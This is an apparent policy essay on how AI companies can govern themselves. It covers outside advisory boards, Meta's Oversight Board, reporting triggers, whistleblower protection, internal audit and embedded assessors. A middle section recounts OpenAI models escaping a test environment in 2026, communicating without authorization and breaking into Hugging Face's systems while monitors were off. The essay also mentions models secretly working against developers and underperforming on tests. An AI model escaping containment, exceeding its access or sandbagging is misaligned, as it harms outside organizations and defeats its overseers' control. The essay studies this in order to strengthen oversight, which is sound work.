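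In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, who would advise on where useful cyber abilities become dangerous. The council would start with cybersecurity and later expand to other subjects. OpenAI promised more details soon, but there is little public information about the council's members or work.

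In August 2026 OpenAI began training a model that soon solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It then asked some leading mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form their own group instead, called AGMAI, and invited others to join. Its nine unpaid members will publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but they have no power over any company's decisions.

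According to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives the group legal and technical help. Members have accepted ordinary confidentiality rules but no other limits on what they say in public. OpenAI can't close the group, which makes it more secure than Google's council or DeepMind Health's panel.

The group's first task was to advise on how to release the new results, and it asked mathematicians for their views through an online form. OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6, about two weeks after the group became public, which left very little time to consult a whole profession about something that could change its members' careers.

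### Deciding on individual customers at Microsoft

Microsoft's internal review committee, Aether, was founded in 2017 and brought together senior people from research, engineering, law and other departments to advise the leadership. A working group on sensitive uses examined particular products and sales. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research leader who helped run Aether, said the company had given up significant sales as a result. In other cases it sold the product but limited what the customer could do with it.

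Since 2019, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has run the sensitive-uses review, drawing on Aether for expertise. Employees report planned uses that meet one of the triggers, and the office's staff examine them and set conditions for going ahead. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. That is far more than any outside council has handled, and the reviewers see a customer's plans before the customer acts on them.

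The public can't judge how good these reviews are, because Microsoft publishes only a few examples. People whom a customer's system might harm can't start a review or read the result. The arrangement is good at catching problems early, but it depends on employees reporting their own deals and managers accepting the loss of money.

### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board gives outsiders the most power. The Oversight Board (2024) describes its mission as improving how Meta treats people and communities. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The board picks a small number of cases, invites public comments, and publishes its decisions with reasons. Meta must carry out the decision on each post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta may reject them.

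In September 2026, the Oversight Board found that a faked video in which a British local politician seemed to attack refugees contained hate speech, and it overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). The board also ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations on Meta's rules (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had to take down both videos but only has to respond to the recommendations, although they could affect thousands of other videos.

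Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and selected the first members with them. Board members now lead the search for new ones. Meta pays all the board's costs through a trust from which it can't take money back. It pledged $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. With another $13 million in May 2026, the pledges total at least $383 million.

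### The bodies compared

| Body | Binding or advisory | Who pays | Who appoints | Company's duty to answer | Still in existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Advisory | Google | Google | None | No, it lasted nine days in 2019 |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Advisory, with the right to publish | DeepMind paid for experts, and members were volunteers | DeepMind | None published | No, it ended after the 2018 move to Google |
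| Axon's AI ethics board | Advisory | Axon | Axon | None that prevented the drone announcement | No, Axon replaced it in 2022 |
| Microsoft's Aether and sensitive-uses review | Aether advises, and the review can set conditions | Microsoft | Microsoft | Inside the company only | Yes, as of Microsoft's 2024 report |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Meta at first, and now mainly the board | In public, within 60 days | Yes, with money through 2028 |
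| OpenAI's wellbeing council | Advisory | OpenAI | OpenAI | None | Yes, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI's non-profit commission | Advisory | OpenAI | OpenAI | None | No, it finished its report in 2025 |
| AGMAI | Advisory | Members are volunteers, with help from the Institute for Advanced Study | Its own members | None | Yes |

Of the outside bodies in the table, only Meta's Oversight Board both makes binding decisions and receives public responses to its advice. It has also lasted the longest, though one case is not enough to establish that its design is the reason.

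### Should AI companies copy the Oversight Board?

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that legislation is too slow to be the only check on AI companies. They want independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Funding would be irrevocable, and the company would have to respond publicly to rulings and advice.

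They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change at will. The Oversight Board, for example, uses international human rights law as well as Meta's own rules. They say that Anthropic, by comparison, has no enforcement mechanism for Claude's constitution, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust is too secretive.

The board's record gives Yoshino and Lemos some support. It has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta changed how it labels AI-generated content in 2024, partly in response to the board. No advisory council at another company has published anything comparable. But Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in the board's reputation, and a 75% adoption rate could mean that the board is persuasive or that it recommends things Meta was already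 willing to do. Counting partial adoptions as successes also makes the record look better.

The board's narrow remit is a more serious problem. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more people than any single post, but the board had no power to stop them. Three months later, it criticized Meta for announcing them hastily. An AI company could comfortably accept the same arrangement, in which an outside board might rule that the chatbot should have answered one user's question, while the company alone decided whether to launch adult mode.

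The board is also slow. It normally has up to 90 days to decide a case, though it can hear urgent cases faster, and it took almost four months to rule on Facebook's January 2021 suspension of Donald Trump. Ninety days may be acceptable for a post that Meta can restore afterwards, but it would be too long for a model release like Astra, which OpenAI cleared 25 days after warning the public about it. A board that took 90 days would have ruled long after customers had the model. The board has also issued only about three decisions a month, or more than 200 in about five and a half years, for services with billions of users.

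Company funding is harder to judge. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't punish the board for a ruling by taking back money it has already paid, but it can decline to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding in 2026 and might end it after 2028, that staff expected more layoffs, and that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May, the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced the extra money in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* and said Meta would keep referring cases. The new money doesn't settle what happens in 2029, so members who want the board to survive have a reason to consider Meta's reaction when they rule.

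The Oversight Board has begun to look for work beyond Meta. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) includes more work on AI and young people, for Meta and for the wider industry, in the board's plans for the year. In July the board published a study of 10 AI models from six providers. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections (EconoTimes, *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*). *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the study as an attempt to extend the board's influence. The research is useful, but the board's binding power comes from its agreement with Meta, so the other providers can ignore the findings.

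Meta's Oversight Board judges a video or a few paragraphs of text that anyone can view, while a ruling on an AI model may depend on secret test results and months of technical work. Human rights law also covers censorship in detail but gives much less guidance on how long a 15-year-old should talk to a chatbot. An AI board would therefore have to develop many of its own standards, and people would reasonably question its authority to do so.

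AI companies shouldn't use an outside board for decisions about severe risks. Those decisions require technical staff, access to confidential evidence and an answer within days, which a committee of directors can provide more easily. An outside board is better suited to decisions that affect many people, depend on disputed values and are easy to reverse. For example, it could make binding rulings on account bans and on features for users under 18. It could have ordered OpenAI to keep adult mode off until age checks misclassified fewer than, say, 1% of minors as adults.

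On other subjects, the board could give advice, and the company would have to respond publicly within 30 days, or before the launch if the advice concerned one. To protect the board's funding, the company could pay for five years in advance and add another year's money every year. If the company then decided to stop funding the board, the board would still have money for four more years.

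## Getting bad news to the body and protecting those who bring it

A governance body usually hears only what managers decide to tell it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's managers saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so they may not have thought the board needed to know. But directors can't oversee a launch they don't know about, whatever their legal powers.

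Bad news also gets lost without anyone hiding it. An engineer who notices something odd may not know that another team noticed the same thing a month earlier. Her manager may cut her five-page note to one line, and an executive may then leave that line out of the board's papers because the problem seems to be fixed.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that its staff had several chances to stop the tests earlier.

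In late May, an internal team saw AI agents communicating in unauthorized ways and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

That advice looks bad now, but it had some logic, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack things and so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. NASA's managers reasoned similarly before the loss of *Columbia*. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so they came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

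On July 5, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had seriously compromised it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' unauthorized communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the models were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

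Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew its models were involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected its models to the attack only on July 20, after a new security alert, and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

OpenAI published two accounts of these events on August 26, and the second comes much closer to admitting fault. In the technical report, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in escalating the warnings contributed to the incident.

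METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the models' behavior independently. The public account of what staff knew and decided still comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how it is portrayed. More may come out through the courts or state investigators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

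### When the Safety and Security Committee heard

OpenAI has not publicly said when it first told its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the incident. The earliest firm evidence that the committee knew is from July 24, three days after the public disclosure, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with oversight from the SSC. OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls, according to SecurityBrief US.

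The committee was therefore involved in the response, but nobody outside the company knows whether it heard about the May observations, the June alert or the July 5 compromise at the time. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the SSC informed and what the committee did in response.

The committee may have known even though no date has been published. But if the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the other team had seen in May, they could not have explained it to the SSC, which would have needed another source. OpenAI writes that during its response after July 20, teams reported regularly to executive leadership. This is normal in a crisis, but it leaves executives to choose what directors hear.

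### Events that someone must report

The simplest remedy is a fixed reporting trigger, an event that requires a named person to tell the committee by a deadline, whether or not that person thinks it matters. The on-call staff in June had to judge whether to stop a test. Under a fixed trigger, they would also have had to report their decision.

The following triggers would suit a company that tests models with dangerous abilities. The last column shows when each would have applied at OpenAI in 2026.

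| Event | Deadline for telling the committee | At OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a network or system that staff had closed to it | 24 hours | Late May |
| Staff trace a security alert to a model and let the test continue | The next morning | June 27 |
| A model takes control of part of the company's own systems | The same day | July 5 |
| Staff want to restart a test that they stopped for safety or security reasons | Before the restart | July 7 |
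| A model may have harmed an outside organization | Immediately | July 20 |

The trigger on restarting a test would probably have helped most. Before July 7, someone would have had to tell the committee what had gone wrong, what staff had fixed and what they still didn't understand. By then the committee would already have received three notices about agents getting past their limits. It might still have allowed the restart, since responders had repaired every weakness they knew of. But a member could have asked why the agents were talking to one another, and someone would have had to find the team that saw this in May to answer.

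Sending the committee too many notices would be as bad as sending none. If monitors raise 50 alerts a week and the committee receives them all, its part-time members will get 2,600 emails a year and ignore them. Only a few clearly defined events should therefore trigger a notice, and someone who works for the committee should read the notices first. Managers could also define an event so narrowly that it never seems to occur. To catch this, the committee could examine 20 randomly chosen closed alerts each quarter.

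OpenAI is now writing its own triggers for incidents in which models misbehave. The triggers will depend on severity and cover events such as attempts to get around security boundaries. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to define who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. These are good changes, and the rule on restarts directly addresses the mistake of July 7. But the escalation plan in the technical report lists no event that requires anyone to tell the SSC.

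A trigger works only if someone detects the event. OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the evaluations that led to the attack. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Records, staff and analysts

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the SSC demand reports. A right to read the underlying records is stronger, because a report contains only what its author knows and chooses to include. The committee would probably have learned from a report on June 27 that staff had investigated an alert and found no need to stop a test, but the records might have shown that similar things had been happening for weeks.

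OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general help a little. They let Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. This prevents executives from telling the company's board one thing and the SSC another, but it doesn't help when executives tell neither about a problem.

The SSC has no publicly known analysts of its own. If it had employed one who asked on July 6 for every unusual incident since April involving the same models, she would have had a good chance of finding the May observation, because she would have been looking across teams while each team was trying to solve its own problem. Such an analyst would need permission to search incident records without asking the managers responsible for them. To limit the security risk, the company could give her read-only access on its own machines and log every file she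 opened.

Committee members should also be able to speak to any employee without a manager present. In quiet times, a short private meeting with the head of security every month would be enough. Employees should know that they too can ask for a meeting, without having to tell their manager first.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

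OpenAI dismissed the researchers between about September 28 and October 1, though some reports can give the impression that it did so on October 9, the day it publicly defended its decision. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a letter published on Thursday, October 8, the researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week". The company used the same words in its statement the next day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

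OpenAI says an investigation found that the dismissed researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not specify them. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

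The researchers give a separate explanation for each case. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received access to help with recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and found that the department had not. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

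Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They had also heard rumors about the sharing of a memo to the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them.

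The letter asks OpenAI to keep its September 12 promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', and to stop developments that make models harder to monitor. It also asks the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood.

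The public can't tell who is right, because companies often have legal and privacy reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, and the three have an interest in presenting their conduct well. The cases may also differ. Wang, for example, could have made an honest mistake that OpenAI judged too harshly, while someone else broke an important rule. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who took a sensible middle position. He thought safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal in judging such a drastic step.

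The letter mentions that 394 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development, which is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated open disagreement. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the one person who regularly speaks to an outside investigator.

The dismissals also resemble OpenAI's dismissal in April 2024 of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom it accused of leaking. He later said he had sent outside researchers a planning document after removing the sensitive parts, and that the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Neither case proves retaliation, but an employee who knows about both will think carefully before emailing a director or an evaluator.

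If employees stay silent for this reason, the committee loses information, however strong OpenAI's evidence against all three is. Vague public reasons make silence more likely because colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid. A company that can't publish its evidence could let someone independent of management examine it. It isn't clear whether the SSC examined the evidence in this case.

### David Robinson resigns

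On October 3, a few days after the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson explaining why he had left OpenAI. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years, he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

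Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He writes that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that Robinson never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

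He argues that the problem is OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. This objection to fixed triggers is hard to dismiss, especially because he led the drafting of the company's main safety rules. If everyone is rushing to the next launch, requiring another form may change nothing. The Hugging Face case partly supports him, since staff noticed the warnings and still carried on.

But it also suggests where rules can help. A busy engineer who is required to send a two-line notice doesn't need to reflect on the company's culture. The notice only has to reach someone with time to think about it, such as an analyst with no launch to prepare for. Robinson believes the pressure to be safer has to come from outside the company. A committee with its own staff is only partly outside, but it is more likely to apply that pressure than a team with a release date.

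Some online commenters dismissed the essay, arguing that people who have made money from AI can afford to criticize it. They suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but the suspicion is mostly misplaced, because a former employee who still owns OpenAI shares loses money if his criticism hurts the company.

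Robinson was in a position to describe a culture problem to the SSC months before he described it to the public. Committees should interview every senior safety employee who leaves, without managers present and preferably before their last day. These people know the company well and have less to fear from their managers than employees who stay do.

### Channels for reporting a breach

An employee who thinks the company has broken its own safety framework needs to know whom to tell. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the policy on raising concerns that it refers to, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 has applied to both companies since January 2026.

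| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Any employee | Any member of staff | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Who receives the report? | The company, through channels that include a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or a director if the report is about the RSO | A manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority |
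| Can it be anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
| Does the board hear? | The framework sets no schedule | The RSO regularly tells the board about substantial cases | Officers and directors must hear at least every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing |

As written, Anthropic's promise was better because it gave the board regular reports of breaches and let complaints bypass the RSO. But it offered no similar route for complaints about the chief executive. A complaint about a decision he and the RSO made together should go straight to a director or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

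OpenAI commits in its framework to tracking and investigating reports, but it would be more reassuring if they went to the SSC rather than the company's own managers. SB 53 now partly addresses this by requiring quarterly updates to directors. It also requires the company to give anyone who reports anonymously a monthly update on their report, which is useful because people stop using a hotline if they never hear back.

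A quarterly update is still far too slow for some problems. Four days passed between the restart of OpenAI's evaluations and the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports about severe risks should reach the committee and management at the same time.

Anonymous reporting offers limited protection. If only four people saw a test fail, their manager will quickly guess who reported it. Investigators also find it hard to follow up a one-line message because they can't question the sender. An outside firm could run the reporting channel and pass questions back and forth without revealing the employee's name. But in a small team, protecting employees from retaliation matters more than hiding who made the report.

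Companies have sometimes discouraged people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after *Vox* reported on them, and Altman said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy not to use such agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

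SB 53 forbids a company to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a concern if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard gives managers a good reason to keep careful records.

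SB 53 gives strong protection, but only to certain employees who report certain problems to certain people. An engineer on a product team who finds a danger may not be a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected crime or other breach of law. Slow harm to teenagers is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's list of people an employee may tell also leaves out outside evaluators and journalists. The three OpenAI researchers don't say in their letter that they had reported a breach to anyone on that list, so SB 53 may give them little help, whatever the real reasons for their dismissal.

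SB 53 also may not protect an employee who writes directly to the SSC. The law protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, but the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and Kolter is not a director of the company that employs her. A court might well decide that he has that authority, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to its policy.

### Keeping secrets without silencing people

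AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI's responders found a serious flaw in another company's software in July, they told that company privately, because publishing the details would have helped criminals exploit it. A stolen copy of a frontier model could do far more damage than that flaw. A company that let every employee decide alone what to tell outsiders would soon lose secrets that protect the public as well as its profits.

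These reasons hardly apply when an employee speaks to the company's own oversight committee. Its members and analysts are already bound to keep secrets, so the added security risk is small. No confidentiality rule should restrict what an employee can tell them, including technical details, drafts and complaints about executives. Employees who trust this route will also have less reason to go to a journalist.

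Speaking to outside evaluators is riskier but necessary, since an investigator who receives only approved summaries can't check much. Before an investigation begins, the company should write down who may talk to the evaluators, what they may share and who will settle unclear cases within one working day. Each investigation should have at least two contacts, so that it doesn't stall if one leaves. If the rules are still changing, as the researchers say they were during the Hugging Face investigation, the company should respond to an honest mistake with a correction first.

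The company can reasonably be stricter about public statements. It can forbid employees from publishing security flaws or unreleased research, but it should let them say that they think a launch is too early. The hard cases fall in between, such as when an employee can't explain why a launch is dangerous without describing a secret method. She should take that concern to the committee, and to the government if the committee does nothing.

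The company should also have to get the committee's agreement before dismissing anyone who has reported a severe risk or worked with outside investigators in the past year. If managers fear a leak, they could suspend the person's access the same day and keep paying her while a lawyer for the committee examines the evidence. Managers could still dismiss someone who had stolen secrets. If OpenAI's evidence against the three researchers is as clear as the company says, a review like this would have delayed their dismissal by perhaps a week.

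## Checking whether the bodies work

Suppose a company requires staff to tell its oversight committee within 24 hours whenever a model reaches a closed network, and after a year the committee has received no notices. Either no model reached a closed network or nobody reported it. The head of safety can't give a convincing answer because he runs the reporting system, and part-time directors can't search a year of network records. The directors need someone else, inside or outside the company, to check.

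### What internal auditors do

Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, is meant to check whether governance bodies work. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as a team that continually assesses how well a company manages risk. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board's audit committee, and senior managers can't interfere with the team's work.

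The safety team still judges how dangerous a model is. In the example above, internal auditors would search the year's network records for models that had reached closed systems and compare these cases with the notices. If they found three cases and no notices, directors would know that the rule had failed, even if all three cases were harmless.

People also use "internal audit" for any check by a company's own staff. A researcher who looks for ways to misuse an unreleased model and reports them to the head of research is doing an internal audit in this looser sense. Her work may be useful, but the board might never hear about it.

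Outside auditors can also examine a company's risk management. Schuett notes that they typically examine a company at a single point in time, and that AI companies may not want to show them sensitive research. Internal auditors work at the company all year, so they can also learn about its unwritten habits. Schuett concludes that companies should have both kinds of auditor.

Most public companies have internal auditors, and EU law requires banks to have them. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have one. Even an existing audit team may not check AI safety. It could spend the whole year on payroll, revenue and passwords unless the board adds release reviews and safety committees to its plan.

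### Is internal audit worth having?

Schuett expects that auditors would find weaknesses in risk management before they hurt anyone, give directors a more accurate picture, show outsiders that the company follows good practice, and give whistleblowers someone to talk to. For a governance body, the most important of these is giving directors a more accurate picture. Showing outsiders good practice mainly benefits the company, whose reputation could improve whether or not its auditors found anything.

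The American phone company WorldCom illustrates why the reporting line matters. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, discovered that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud. Cooper reported to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks.

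WorldCom's auditors had some advantages that an AI company's auditors would lack. Accounting fraud leaves false entries in a ledger, and accountants agree on what a correct entry looks like. An auditor who suspects that a model performed badly on purpose in a dangerous-capability test has no equivalent record to check. She could still find out who chose the test, whether anyone changed the pass mark, and when the committee received the results.

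Schuett also admits that internal audit is expensive, slows people down and depends on having auditors who are able and willing to find faults, and that there isn't much empirical evidence for its benefits. He cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that companies trying to build AGI should have an internal audit team. The survey suggests that people who know the field find the idea sensible, but they had no results from AI companies on which to base their answers.

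Internal auditors can become careless too, so their profession's standards require someone outside the company to assess each internal audit team at least once every five years. That interval may be fine for an insurer, but an AI company could replace its models, safety framework and head of safety several times before the first assessment.

### Choosing what to audit, and how often

A company that wants internal audit has four main choices to make, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The first is whether to examine models, the systems around them or the governance above them. Gomez and colleagues compare these levels as follows:

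| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, and the response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Safety committees, release decisions, and how staff pass on warnings | Slowly | Low | Low |
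| All three | The whole chain from the test to the decision | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings come from auditing standards and earlier research, and nobody has tested them by comparing AI companies. They are plausible, though, because a new way of getting past a model's filters can make last month's audit of those filters useless, while a committee's powers may stay the same for two years.

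For a company with little money to spend on audits, governance is the best place to start because it is the cheapest level to audit and outside testers rarely examine it. But a committee could pass a governance audit by meeting on time, reading the whole file and voting, even if the tests in the file were worthless. Auditors should therefore also pick one or two releases a year and have a specialist rerun the most important tests.

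The second choice is whether to use an in-house team or an outside firm. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues favor combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This suits AI companies particularly well because few people can judge a frontier model's tests, and even fewer of them want to work as auditors. The company's own auditors could handle the most sensitive records, while the specialists see only what they need.

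The third choice is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate a company releases three or four a year, so an annual audit of only the latest release would miss at least two. Auditing every release in full would leave staff little time for anything else. A better plan might be to audit the committee's powers once a year, check incident reports every quarter, and run automatic checks on access records continuously.

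The fourth choice, which information auditors may see, involves the hardest trade-off. Organization charts and policies are safe to share but prove little. Interviews, incident records, code and monitoring logs are much better evidence, but anyone with access to them might leak them or be hacked. Gomez and colleagues discuss several ways to limit that risk, including tiers of access, time limits and secure rooms. For example, an auditor checking whether staff reported every serious incident needs the incident records and the logs, but not a copy of the model's weights.

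### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to focus on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that government institutes and private testers examined early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. But Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal uses or how it responds to alarms.

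METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only if the companies approved it. The exercise covers whole companies and is meant to happen periodically, so it doesn't depend on a launch date.

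Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company. On September 12, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
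| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site from early December, with a larger assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Problems that arise during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

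The four groups are well qualified, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to give them anything else.

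Assessors also have limited contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also criticized OpenAI for not giving anyone in the program access to its internal Slack messages.

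OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting carefully is reasonable, since an outsider with access to every Slack channel could learn a lot about customers, salaries and unreleased products. The rule on unapproved employees is much harder to justify. An engineer who has noticed a problem can't discuss it properly with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and some employees will say nothing, given that OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact only weeks before the pilots began.

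### Disputes, publication and conflicts of interest

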